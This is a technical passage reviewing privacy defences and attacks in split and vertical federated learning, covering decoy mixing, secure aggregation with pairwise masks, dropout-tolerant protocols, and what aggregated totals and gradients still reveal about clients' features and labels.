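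The accuracy also depends on an extra step in which each client keeps some of its masks to itself. On handwriting from 190 writers, training with masks but without this step reached 68.41% accuracy, well below the 78.53% of ordinary training. Adding the step raised accuracy to 81.89%.

This method hides little from the server, which distributes the frozen weights and the probabilities at the start of each round and lacks only the client's latest score updates and the draw. The draw becomes easier to predict as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues used the same attack on the masked network as on the undefended one, so their pictures do not show what a server could do if it used the probabilities.

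### Mixing private texts with decoys

In *The Art of Mixology*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose MixGuard for language models in a U-shaped split. The client inserts secret random tokens into its text, runs the text and several decoys through its layers, and sends the server only mixtures of the outputs.

A small example with one decoy shows the arithmetic. Let the private partial output be h = (3, 0.5) and the decoy's be u = (1, 2). The client forms two mixtures:

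- 3h + 2u = (11, 5.5)
- 2h + 2u = (8, 5)

The difference between the two vectors is h, so a server that received both could recover h by subtracting. The client therefore mixes them again with a secret, reversible rule. For example, it might send their sum, p = (19, 10.5), and the first plus twice the second, q = (27, 15.5). The server runs its layers on p and q separately and returns both results. The client reverses the second mixing and subtracts one result from the other. This would give exactly the server's output for h if the server's layers were linear. Because they are not, a small calibration network, trained on public text, corrects the error. On the way back, the client adds noise to the gradients, with more noise where the calibration error is larger.

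Chen and colleagues tested MixGuard on eight tasks. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 45.5% of the mathematical word problems in GSM8K with the defence and 46.9% without it. On a test of grammatical judgement, accuracy was 84.6% with the defence and 83.8% without it. The largest drop was in turning structured data into sentences, where the same model's score on a standard quality measure fell from 43.22 without the defence to 39.65 with it.

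The table gives the reconstruction results for GSM8K as ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words the reconstruction shares with the original in the same order. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Attack | Information used | Undefended | MixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | Partial outputs | 0.760 | 0.042 |
| TAG | Gradients | 0.743 | 0.303 |
| LAMP | Gradients | 0.744 | 0.272 |
| BiSR | Both | 0.424 | 0.106 |

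MixGuard protects the partial outputs better than the gradients, from which the attacks still recovered a fair amount. Even without a defence, BiSR recovered less than the other attacks, which raises doubt about the attacks because BiSR uses both the partial outputs and the gradients and should be the strongest. Chen and colleagues did not test the kind of search that Fan and Wang used to recover over 99% of tokens from unprotected partial outputs.

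MixGuard was also tested against attackers who knew how it works. The most successful one simulated the mixing on Wikipedia text with its own random matrices and trained a network to undo it. It scored 0.292 on GSM8K, about seven times the 0.042 of the standard attack on partial outputs. When the attacker also inserted random tokens into its training texts, the score fell below 0.05, because its tokens differed from the client's. A small change in the attack's design therefore determined whether the defence looked very strong or only moderately strong.

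Another attack seems worth trying. In the example above, h equals 3p − 2q, so a server that guessed the numbers 3 and −2 would have the private partial output. That output is always a weighted sum of the messages, with one secret weight per message, because the client's own decoding relies on this. Chen and colleagues used three messages when they varied the number of decoys, so the server would need to find only three numbers per batch, while the partial output contains many thousands. A server that knows the model's public starting weights could search for a combination that looks like the output of real text. The secret tokens would still be mixed into whatever it recovered, and the search might fail for other reasons, but neither of the strategies that Chen and colleagues tested includes such a search.

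### Why the results are not guarantees

Experiments test a defence only against the attacks that researchers ran, whereas a proof of privacy would have to cover every attack, including those not yet invented. This gap matters more than usual here because the server can store every partial output it receives, study the defence, and later train a new decoder on defended outputs. Researchers who tune a defence against known attacks cannot respond in the same way. Zhu and colleagues report that their passive attack withstood the countermeasures they tried.

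Training against a simulated attacker does not close the gap. The loss is defined against the best possible decoder, but the client finds only the best one that a single network design reaches in a limited number of training steps. A real attacker can use a larger network, more data or a different method.

Several of the papers do contain theorems, but these prove something narrower than privacy:

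- **Removing unneeded signal.** Samragh and colleagues prove that their rule minimises the entropy (roughly, the variety) of what the client sends for a given error in the server's first layer. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed partial outputs. It does not limit how accurately an attacker can infer a particular attribute, and the toy network shows that the remaining signal can determine a measurement exactly.
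- **Two client models.** Zhang, Yan and colleagues prove that a surrogate converges to the average of the two client models if all three are linear and the two groups of records have the same covariance. The result concerns an attacker who fits one surrogate by least squares. It does not apply to one who fits two surrogates or uses neighbourhoods, as VENOM does.
- **Random masks.** Wang and colleagues derive a minimum reconstruction error by adding up a term for each wrong mask the server might guess. Each term contains the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records where the guessed and real masks differ. If the matrix is singular, that eigenvalue is zero and the term vanishes. In the toy network, this happens whenever the two masks differ in a single weight. The minimum can therefore be zero or close to it, which is no guarantee.

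Wang and colleagues also offer a differential-privacy theorem, which does cover every attack. But it requires the client to add noise to its partial outputs, which is what masking was meant to avoid. The noise alone gives a privacy loss of ε, where smaller is better, and masking improves this to

ln((1 − cᵈ) × exp(ε) + cᵈ).

Here d is the number of weights, and c, which is below 0.5, is the smallest probability with which the client may keep or drop a weight. With only 100 weights, cᵈ is less than 10⁻³⁰, so the result is practically equal to ε. Real client models have far more weights, so the masks add almost nothing to the guarantee, which comes from the noise.

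The measured resistance is still useful, because a server that has only today's published attacks would recover much less from a client using MixGuard than from an undefended one. But the protection could shrink without warning, as it did for Model Rake, and the client cannot take back the partial outputs it has already sent. Chen and colleagues warn that their results do not rule out all privacy risk, and advise anyone with sensitive data to test the defence against the threats they expect.

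### The defenders' case

Defenders of obfuscation reply that methods with proofs of privacy need too much time and data traffic for most uses. Samragh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the best cryptographic method of the time needed about half an hour and 32 gigabytes of traffic to classify one ImageNet photograph. A voice assistant with millions of users could not work that way. Their own method reduces traffic because the client sends fewer numbers.

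Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison for training on the grammar task. The figures for encrypted training are their estimates.

| Method | Computation per text | Traffic per text |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.037 seconds | 8 MB |
| MixGuard | 0.113 seconds | 40 MB |
| Training on encrypted data | 4,455 seconds | 1,920 MB |

MixGuard triples the computation and multiplies the traffic by five, which is a burden for a phone but tiny compared with the overhead of encryption. The other methods add less. ResSFL increased the client's arithmetic by 27%, not counting the training done beforehand, and Model Rake lengthened training by 7% to 10%. Obfuscation also works for a single client, when there are no other clients' partial outputs to hide its own among.

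The argument is convincing against computing on encrypted data, where the server must run a whole network without seeing any of the numbers. It is much weaker against secure aggregation, which only has to hide the separate terms of a sum, so the server can run its layers on the unencrypted total.

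## How does secure aggregation hide one client's partial output?

In secure aggregation, each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its partial output before sending it. The masks cancel when the server adds up all the clients' messages, so the server gets the correct total, while each message on its own looks like random noise. Unlike model-level obfuscation, this protection has a proof, but the proof holds only under conditions that some published split learning designs don't meet.

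*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents the standard scheme, designed for phones that jointly train a keyboard model. It also suits a vertical split, where the server needs only the sum of the partial outputs.

### One step with masks

Suppose three clients hold different columns of the same record, and their partial outputs are the single numbers 0.6, 1.4 and −0.1. The true total is 1.9. One step runs as follows.

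1. Before training, every pair of clients agrees on a secret seed. Each client publishes one key and keeps another private, and any two clients can compute the same secret from their own private key and the other's public key. This is Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The server passes on the public keys but cannot compute the secrets from them.
2. Each pair feeds its seed to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Both clients get the same stream, so they never have to send the masks themselves. Here the masks are r₁₂ = 7, r₁₃ = 12 and r₂₃ = 5.
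3. Each client rounds its partial output to an integer, because masks cancel exactly only in whole-number arithmetic. The clients have agreed to allow values from −1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, numbered 0 to 5. Their outputs become 3, 5 and 2.
4. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it. All sums are modulo 16, which means that they wrap around like the hours on a clock: 16 becomes 0, and −1 becomes 15.
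5. The server adds the three messages modulo 16 and gets 10.
6. The server converts the total back. Ten steps of 0.5 make 5, and each of the three clients started counting from −1, so the result is 5 − 3 = 2.

| Client | Partial output | Integer | With masks | Message (modulo 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 + 7 + 12 = 22 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 5 − 7 + 5 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 − 12 − 5 = −15 | 1 |
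| Total | 1.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The difference between 2 and 1.9 is rounding error, which finer steps make negligible. A real partial output has many numbers, so each pair of clients needs a separate mask for each number in each record's output across the batch. The backward pass needs no masks, because the server sends all the clients the same gradient.

### What the proof guarantees

Cryptographers state the guarantee in terms of a simulator, a procedure that is given only the total and produces fake messages. If the fake messages have the same probabilities as the real ones, the server can learn nothing from the real messages beyond the total. In the example, the simulator picks the first two messages at random from 0 to 15 and chooses the third so that all three add up to 10 modulo 16. The real messages have exactly this distribution, with each of the 256 possible combinations equally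 likely.

The server cannot work out the individual values by guessing, because every set of values that adds up to 10 fits the messages equally well. For example, the values 0, 5 and 5 would have produced the same messages, 6, 3 and 1, with masks of 7, 15 and 5.

This is perfect secrecy, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it requires truly random masks. If the masks come from a generator, the guarantee is that no feasible computation can tell the real messages from the fakes, provided the generator and the key agreement are secure. Both guarantees protect the messages, but neither limits what the total itself reveals about a record.

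The guarantee and the correctness of the total depend on several conditions:

- **Fresh masks.** If client 1 used the same masks in the next step and its message rose from 6 to 8, the server would know that its value had risen by 2.
- **Uniform masks.** Every number from 0 to R − 1, where R is the modulus, must be equally likely.
- **At least two clients outside any collusion.** If client 2 gives the server its value and its masks, the server learns that clients 1 and 3 hold 5 between them, but r₁₃ still hides how the 5 divides. If client 3 joins in as well, client 1's value is exposed. No protocol that reveals the total can prevent this.
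- **A modulus larger than any possible total.** Three values of at most 5 can add up to 15, so 16 is the smallest safe modulus. With a modulus of 8, the values would stay hidden, but the server would get 2 instead of 10.
- **Genuine keys.** A malicious server could replace the clients' public keys with its own and remove the masks. An honest-but-curious server passes the keys on unchanged.

### Why the sums must wrap around

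Without wrapping, a masked message can reveal a client's value. Suppose two clients hold values from 0 to 3. Each pair of masks is two random numbers from 0 to 3. One client adds the difference between them to its value, and the other subtracts it. The difference lies between −3 and 3, so if the sums do not wrap, a message can be anything from −3 to 6. A client can send 6 only if its value is 3 and the difference contributes another 3, so a 6 proves that the value was 3. In the same way, a −3 proves that the value was 0.

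This reveals more than the total does. If the total is 4, the first client's value could be 1, 2 or 3, but a message of 6 shows that it is 3. A difference of 3 comes up once in 16 draws. If a partial output has 64 numbers and all four values are equally common, the server can expect to learn about two of the numbers exactly. The other messages also leak information, because small differences are more likely than large ones. A message of 5 is twice as likely to come from a value of 3 as from a value of 2.

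The problem gets worse when the server receives the same value many times under fresh masks, which could happen when a trained model processes the same record repeatedly. Because the differences average zero, the server can average the messages to estimate the value. After 100 messages, the average is typically within 0.16 of the true value. Averaging reveals nothing if the scheme uses wrapping and uniform masks.

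Tran and colleagues omit the wrapping in their description of the PBM-VFL protocol. They draw masks from the range of a single value and let the messages run from −(M − 1)b to Mb, for M clients whose values are below b. They call the result perfectly secure, but as described it has the leak shown above. The scheme they cite, by Bonawitz and colleagues, includes the modulus. The leak is easy to fix if clients draw masks from the full range up to a modulus larger than any total and reduce every message modulo that number. This adds no traffic, since wrapped messages span a smaller range than unwrapped ones.

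### Why the server has to add or average

Masks cancel only when the server adds the clients' outputs or averages them, since an average is a rescaled sum. Taking the maximum or the product of masked numbers gives a meaningless result. The survey *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network* (2026) reports that the server in a vertical split normally concatenates the partial outputs. Each client's output then has its own place in the list, where no other client's mask can cancel its mask. No protocol can avoid this problem if the server has to read the concatenated list, because the list contains every client's output in full.

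In the 2020 comparison by Ceballos and colleagues, averaging came within one percentage point of the best of the five merging methods on all three financial datasets, so the restriction to averaging had little effect on accuracy.

| Method | Works with masks | Financial news | Bank marketing | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| Maximum | No | 76% | 84% | 81% |
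| Product | No | 72% | 82% | 80% |

Ceballos and colleagues suggested averaging in practice, but their comparison is now mostly of historical interest. It used two or four clients and small datasets, and it measured the accuracy of the merging methods, not of training with masks.

In *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Qiu, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the clients apply the server's first layer themselves, which avoids the choice between summing and concatenating. In a test on bank-marketing data, the client with the labels had 57 input numbers, and the other clients had 3 or 20. Each client sent 64 weighted sums of its inputs, and these added up to the output of a single layer applied to all 80 inputs. Only the client with the labels added the layer's constant term, so that it entered the sum once.

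### When a client drops out

Another reason to prefer sums, according to Ceballos and colleagues, is that the server can add up whatever outputs arrive, whereas concatenation needs all of them. Pairwise masks remove this advantage. If client 3 in the first example goes offline before sending its message, the server gets 6 + 3 = 9, although the values of clients 1 and 2 add up to 8. The masks r₁₃ and r₂₃ are still in the total because client 3 never subtracted them. Here they add up to 1 modulo 16, but their sum could have been any value from 0 to 15, so the server cannot use the total.

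Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Before the clients send any masked values, each one divides the secret used to compute its masks into pieces and gives one to every other client. Any t pieces can reconstruct the secret, but fewer reveal nothing about it. When client 3 drops out, the others send the server their pieces of its secret. The server computes r₁₃ and r₂₃, subtracts them and gets 8.

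But client 3 may only have been slow. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a message the server has counted as lost may still arrive later. If client 3's message of 1 now arrives, the server can add back the masks it has just learned, 12 and 5, to get 18, which is 2 modulo 16. The server then has client 3's value without having broken any rule.

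Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give each client a second mask of its own, which it also divides among the others. If client 3's second mask is 9, its late message is 10 instead of 1. When the server removes the pairwise masks, it gets 11, which still includes the second mask. The other clients reveal a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or its second mask if it did not, but never both. Against an honest-but-curious server, this is secure if t is more than half the number of clients.

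The second mask requires an extra exchange even when no client drops out, because the server must always collect the pieces needed to remove it. Capano and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the single-server design, in which the clients have to stay and help remove the masks.

Recovering the sum after a client drops out does not recover that client's data. Losing one phone among thousands hardly matters in horizontal federated learning, but in a vertical split the server loses whole columns of data. With four clients on the financial-news data, Ceballos and colleagues found that summing reached 77% accuracy with every client present, and 74%, 70% and 64% with one, two and three clients missing at prediction time.

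### Blocks and zero-padding in vFedSec

*Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (Qiu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents vFedSec, a protocol that handles dropouts without reconstructing any masks. In vFedSec, one client, the active party, has the labels and some columns for every record. The other clients form groups, and the members of each group hold the same columns for different people.

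Suppose the active party is a bank, and the other clients are a group of two hospitals and a group of two insurers. A batch contains three people. The first hospital has treated person A, and the second has treated B and C. Each hospital fills the gaps in its list with zeros:

- first hospital: (a, 0, 0)
- second hospital: (0, b, c)

The sum is (a, b, c), the same as if one hospital had treated all three patients. Each hospital masks its whole list, including the zeros. The server cannot tell from the messages which hospital treated whom, because a masked zero looks as random as any other masked number.

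The server's input is a concatenation of blocks, one for each group, and the clients' outputs are added only within a block. The bank contributes to every block. For person A, the hospital block is the sum of the bank's output for that block, the first hospital's output and a zero from the second hospital. The insurer block is the sum of another part of the bank's output and the output of A's insurer. Each block therefore combines nonzero outputs from only two parties for any one record, however many clients take part. Adding all the outputs into one list would combine outputs from three parties.

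This makes collusion more damaging. If the bank colludes with the server, the server can subtract the bank's part from every block and read the outputs of all the hospitals and insurers. If the first hospital colludes, the server learns the bank's part of the hospital block for person A. Qiu and colleagues assume in their threat model that the server doesn't collude with any client, but they later describe the method as robust to collusion between the server and the clients without labels, which is wrong for these blocks.

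The paper proves that the masked messages within a group look random apart from their sum. It concludes that the method prevents both data reconstruction and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data. This conclusion is too strong, because the proof does not cover what the server can infer from the two-party sums.

If a client drops out, the server discards the block for that client's group, including the bank's part. The server then rescales the remaining blocks so that each number averages zero over the batch, and fills the missing block with zeros. Nobody reveals any masks, so a late message does no harm. But if one hospital drops out, the server loses the hospital data for the whole batch, including data for patients of the hospital that stayed.

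Qiu and colleagues compared this with discarding every training round in which a client dropped out. They simulated a 30% or 40% chance of dropouts in each round on two tabular datasets and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. vFedSec's AUC was 1.1 to 17.5 percentage points higher after 30 rounds but only 0.2 to 3.8 points higher after 50, so the main benefit is faster training.

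### The comparison with homomorphic encryption

Qiu and colleagues report that vFedSec is at least 690 times faster than homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and cuts traffic by a factor of at least 9.6. The figures cover one setup phase and five training rounds.

| Measurement | vFedSec | Homomorphic encryption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time, active party, income data | 0.738 seconds | 509.3 seconds | 690 |
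| Processor time, other clients, bank data | 0.163 seconds | 111.3 seconds | 682 |
| Traffic, active party, bank data | 0.88 MB | 8.41 MB | 9.6 |

The second row shows that "at least 690" is slightly too high, but the choice of baseline matters more. Qiu and colleagues estimated the overhead of a competing system instead of running one. They encrypted a matrix of weights and multiplied it once per aggregation, using Microsoft's SEAL library from Python. The estimate leaves out decryption and repeated exchanges, so it understates the overhead of encryption. However, they note that in a smaller test of matrix multiplication, the encrypted version ran in nested Python loops, which are slow. Better-engineered encryption could narrow the gap, though it probably wouldn't close it.

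The overhead relative to unprotected split learning is a better measure of whether masking is practical. On the bank data, masking and the encryption of record identifiers added 22% to the active party's processor time and about 20% to its traffic. They tripled the other clients' processor time, but only from 0.05 to 0.16 seconds.

### What newer protocols have changed

Most research on secure aggregation focuses on federated learning with many phones, where pairwise masks add substantial overhead. Because n clients form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 1,000 clients need almost 500,000 seeds. Messages also grow because the modulus must be large enough for the largest possible total. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit numbers each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. For a vertical split with three clients, 256 records per batch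 and 64 numbers per record, their formula gives only 1.14 times as much.

In SecAgg+, an early improvement from 2020, each client shares masks with a small random set of neighbours instead of with everyone. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the server's traffic from the order of n² to n log n for n clients. Each sum still takes several rounds of communication, and *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) counts eight for both SecAgg+ and the 2017 version of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol. The number of rounds matters more in split learning, which needs a new sum for every batch, than in federated learning, which can aggregate once after many local training steps.

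In OPA, each client sends a single message per sum, and the masks no longer have to cancel. It uses a generator that turns the sum of several seeds into the sum of their masks, apart from a tiny error that the encoding absorbs.

1. Each client picks its own seed and sends the server its masked values, along with encrypted pieces of the seed for a small committee of other clients.
2. The server forwards the pieces to the committee. Each member adds up the pieces it receives and returns the result.
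3. The server combines these results into the sum of the seeds, expands it into the total mask and subtracts that from the total.

A client that drops out is missing from both totals, so the other clients don't need to repair anything. If its message arrives late, the message stays masked because the committee never helped reveal the client's seed. With 1,000 clients, the server needed 0.31 seconds of computation.

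DisAgg, by Mehmood and colleagues, uses no masks. Each client splits its actual values into secret shares and sends them to the committee. The members add the shares they receive, and the server reconstructs only the total. DisAgg's reported speedup over OPA is 4.6-fold for 100,000 clients with 100,000 numbers each, but committee members have to handle more data.

The latest designs try to reduce the committee's work. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the committee's computation and its traffic with the server constant, regardless of the number of clients or the length of their lists of numbers. With 1,024 clients, it reduced traffic from the server to the committee more than 100-fold compared with two earlier protocols, Flamingo and Willow. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended Willow to 8 million clients. The paper also reports a gap in Willow's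 security proof and closes it by requiring a stronger kind of cryptographic proof from the clients.

Researchers disagree about how well the one-message protocols withstand a malicious server. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou claim that OPA is secure against malicious parties. In *TACITA*, Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues (2025) argue that OPA and Willow let the server manipulate the aggregation and so fall short of full privacy. Their protocol prevents this but needs a trusted system for registering the clients' public keys. The dispute does not affect the honest-but-curious case.

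Little of this progress carries over directly to a vertical split among a few organisations. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou put real federated deployments at 50 to 5,000 clients per round, enough to supply a committee. OPA also requires that fewer than a third of the committee members drop out or are corrupt, so a committee of three could not lose even one. With plain pairwise masks, however, three organisations need only three seeds, and each sends one message per step. If one of them is offline, they can repeat the step later or discard the affected block, as vFedSec does.

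## What does the sum still reveal?

Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution to a total, but the server still learns the total exactly, and in a vertical split each total describes one person. A server that knows all the contributions but one can subtract them from the total to find the last. Even without knowing any of them, it can often learn something about the clients' data. The clients can learn the labels, because the gradient they all receive depends on those labels.

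### One total for every record

In horizontal federated learning, if 100 clients each train on 500 records before sending an update, the server sees one sum that depends on 50,000 records. In a vertical split, the server sees a new sum for each record on every pass over the training data.

Over the course of training, these sums give the server a lot of information. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, four clients each held a quarter of every CIFAR-10 photograph and sent 16 numbers per photograph on each of 600 training passes. The server therefore received 9,600 numbers about each photograph, which itself consists of only 3,072. Successive sums are very similar, so they hold far less information than the count suggests, and in this experiment the clients also added noise.

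The server knows which person each total belongs to because the parties matched their records before training. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one reason vertical training leaks more than horizontal training. A curious server can pick one person and collect all of that person's totals.

### Subtracting the known terms

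Clients that collude with the server can give it their values to subtract from the total. In the earlier example, the three clients' rounded values were 3, 5 and 2. If clients 2 and 3 collude, the server can compute client 1's value as 10 − 5 − 2 = 3.

The server can often learn one term of the sum without colluding with anyone. In many vertical systems, the organisation with the labels also acts as the server and has features of its own, so it always knows its own term. If there is only one other party, secure aggregation protects nothing, because the server can subtract its own term from the sum to get the other party's. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, call two-party training the most extensively studied and practised form.

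A server can also isolate one client's value by subtracting one total from another. In the same example, suppose the trained model processes the record again while client 3 is offline, and the protocol recovers the sum of the other two clients' values. The total falls from 10 to 8, so client 3's value is 2. This difference is exact after training, but only approximate during training because the clients' weights change between passes. A system that keeps working when clients drop out should therefore avoid processing the same record with different groups of clients.

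Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, developed this kind of attack for decentralised federated learning rather than split learning. In that setting there is no central server, and each participant averages its model with its neighbours' models. Secure aggregation shows a participant only the average, but colluding participants in different parts of the network see different averages. If one of them has only one honest neighbour, the colluders can recover that neighbour's model by subtracting their own models from the average.

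With more honest neighbours, the attackers must work out who contributed to each average and with what weight. Yu, Ji and colleagues do this with lattice reduction, a codebreaking technique that finds small whole-number solutions to systems of equations. In tests on images, tables and text, the attack recovered honest participants' updates. Other known methods can reconstruct training data from such updates.

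The attack needs at least as many independent averages as there are honest participants. If everyone sees the same average, the attack has no unique solution, however many participants collude. An ordinary vertical split benefits from this because one server sees one total over a fixed group of clients, but the protection weakens if the group changes.

Other attacks on aggregated updates need a malicious server. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites several of them. One, *Loki*, manipulates the model that the clients train, which an honest-but-curious server would not do.

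### What a single total reveals

If the server knows none of the terms in a total, how much the total reveals about one client depends on how much the other clients' values vary. The table shows how much seeing the total reduces the server's typical error in guessing one client's value. The figures apply when the clients' values are normally distributed with equal variance and the server knows their means and covariances.

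| Clients | Error left if the numbers are unrelated | Error left if they have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 58% |
| 10 | 95% | 67% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic for many systems because the clients hold data about the same person. A customer with a high income at the bank, for example, may also have an expensive policy with the insurer. When the clients' numbers rise and fall together, the sum hides each one poorly, and adding clients helps less.

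One client can also dominate the sum. If three clients have unrelated outputs and one client's vary three times as much as the others', seeing the sum reduces the server's error in estimating that client's outputs to 43% of what it was. The error for each of the other two falls only to 95%. Ordinary training doesn't keep the clients' outputs on the same scale, so the client with the most useful features may end up the most exposed.

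Some totals reveal every client's number. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero. If the clients do this before sending, a total of zero means that every client's number was zero. If there are three clients and each one's number is zero half the time, independently of the others, one total in eight is zero.

A server that knows the clients' weights can learn much more from the sum. In the toy network from the first section, it can work out the bank's and the hospital's measurements from the total (3, 0.5), just as it could from a single client's partial output.

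With more features, whether the server can recover the inputs depends on how many numbers it receives. In the bank-marketing test by Qiu and colleagues, the sum had 64 numbers and the clients had 80 inputs between them, too many to solve for. But 57 of those inputs belonged to the client with the labels. If that client colluded with a server that knew the weights, only 23 inputs would be unknown, and 64 equations are normally more than enough to find them.

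*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that has the whole trained model and infers the other party's features from the model's predictions, without knowing how those features are distributed. A prediction usually contains less information than the total at the cut layer, so a server that sees this total and has the same knowledge of the model should infer the features at least as well.

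A server without the weights could try to train a stand-in for all the clients together, as Zhu and colleagues' attack does for one client. The attack needs example records, which here would have to include every client's features. Their experiments used single clients, so they do not show how well the attack would work on totals.

### What repeated totals reveal

The server can learn about the clients' data from how the totals change during training, even if it never learns their weights. The toy network shows how. In the first step, the server received the total (3, 0.5) and returned the gradient (−0.04, −0.08). The bank and the hospital updated their weights with a step size of 0.1. If the same record comes next, the total is (3.02, 0.54). The first number has grown by 0.02, and the server can use this equation:

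0.02 = 0.1 × 0.04 × (x₁² + x₂²)

The squares appear because each client changes its weight in proportion to its measurement and then multiplies the new weight by the same measurement. The server knows the step size and the gradient, so it learns that x₁² + x₂² = 5. It cannot tell whether the measurements are 2 and 1 or, say, 1 and 2. But if the bank is also the server, it subtracts its own 2² = 4 and finds that the hospital's measurement is either 1 or −1.

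With several records in a batch, the server also learns about products of different records' measurements. *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) works this out for vertical linear and logistic regression, where each party's part of the model is one layer of weighted sums. If X is the table of another party's private features, with one row per record, the attacker can learn XXᵀ, the table of products between all pairs of rows. The paper derives this from two steps on the same batch, but two steps give only one equation per record, so the attacker generally needs about as many steps as the other party has features.

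The products determine the length of every record and the distances between records, but not the individual values. In *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022) prove both points for a two-party system. If the other party has one feature, the label holder can recover it exactly, apart from its sign, with high probability. If the other party has two or more, infinitely many datasets would produce the same observations, because rotating all the records and the weights together doesn't change what the label holder sees.

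That limit is weaker than it sounds because it assumes the attacker knows nothing about the data. Li, Bao and colleagues calculate that, with n private features, the attacker must already know n(n − 1)/2 suitably placed values to remove the ambiguity, or (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 if the attacker has also learned the other party's final weights. With ten features, that is 45 or 36 values, however many records the table has. The attacker can also use ordinary knowledge about the data to reject most rotations, because they would turn ages into fractions and yes-or-no answers into meaningless numbers.

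Li, Bao and colleagues tested the attack on FATE, a widely used framework that encrypts the messages between the parties. These are some of their results for linear regression.

| Dataset | Attacker's features | Victim's features | Records | Share of the victim's data known beforehand | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | 9 | 2 | 9 | None | 0.04% |
| Red wine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4.1% | 0.0004% |
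| Residential building | 55 | 52 | 55 | 44.6% | 0.008% |

The tests were small and gave the attacker unusual advantages. It obtained the victim's final weights by submitting feature values it chose to the victim's model, whereas in many vertical systems the server can submit only a person's identifier. In other runs, it also added invented features to its own data, which fits the term "honest-but-curious" only loosely.

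The need for small batches does not really limit the danger in split learning, though. The attacker in FATE saw only its own gradient for the batch, so it needed at least as many features as records to work out the other party's term for each record. With secure aggregation at the cut layer, the server gets the total for every record directly. If it knows all the other terms, it can subtract them from the total to find the remaining one.

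Weng and colleagues also attacked logistic regression in FATE, but their label holder colluded with the coordinator, which holds the decryption key. Together they therefore knew the victim's term for each record and how the victim's weights changed between passes. Each pass gives one linear equation per record, so ten independent equations expose a victim with ten features. With batches of fewer than 500 records, the attack could recover all the private features in a credit dataset and a vehicle dataset. It failed on a breast-cancer dataset in which the victim had 20 features. The researchers suspect that this dataset had too few records for its number of features.

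An attacker sometimes needs to know much less. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022) show in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that a label holder who knows only the signs of the weights can perfectly reconstruct another party's only feature from enough predictions. This is plausible if the feature runs over a known range such as 0 to 1. The smallest and largest terms the label holder sees then correspond to the ends of the range, and the sign of the weight determines which is which.

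All these results concern simple models, and the equations for repeated totals do not hold exactly when the clients have several layers. The results apply most directly to systems with secure aggregation that deliberately give each client only one layer, such as Qiu and colleagues'. For deeper networks, *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) cites an attack that recovered large batches of data in a vertical setting from shared aggregated gradients. The attack used gradients rather than totals at the cut layer, so it does not show how much data a server could recover from the totals alone.

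### What clients learn from the gradient

Secure aggregation protects the messages that clients send, but it does not protect the gradient that the server sends back to all of them, and this gradient depends on the label.

In the toy network, the prediction was 0.8 and the label was 1, so the server returned (−0.04, −0.08). If the label had been 0, it would have returned (0.16, 0.32). The clients do not know the server's weights, but they can see that the gradients fall into two groups that point in opposite directions. If they know the label of one record, they can work out which label each group has. Adding clients makes it harder for the server to separate their values, but it also reveals the labels to more parties.

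The leak is worse if the server has no layers of its own and turns the total straight into a probability, as in logistic regression. The gradient for a record is the predicted probability minus the label, so if the gradient is −0.2, the label must be 1 and the prediction 0.8. The client can convert 0.8 back into the total, ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and subtract its own term. In a two-party system, the result is the label holder's term, which secure aggregation was supposed to hide.

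A system could instead give each client only the gradient for its own weights, summed over the whole batch. Hu and colleagues show that this does not always hide the labels. If a client with a single layer has at least as many features as there are records in the batch, it can recover a number for each record from the batch gradient. Early in training, when the predictions are still close to neutral, the sign of that number gives the label. If all the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, their formula guarantees correct labels for about the first 28 steps. The number of other parties makes no difference. Larger batches block the attack by an honest-but-curious client.

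A client can also infer labels from its own trained layers, without examining any gradients. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VMask*, describe this as the most powerful label attack on vertical systems. It works as follows:

1. The client takes part in training normally. Its layers learn to produce outputs that help predict the label.
2. It attaches a small prediction network of its own to those layers.
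3. It trains the combination on a few records whose labels it knows, together with its many unlabelled records.
4. It uses the result to predict the label of any record it holds.

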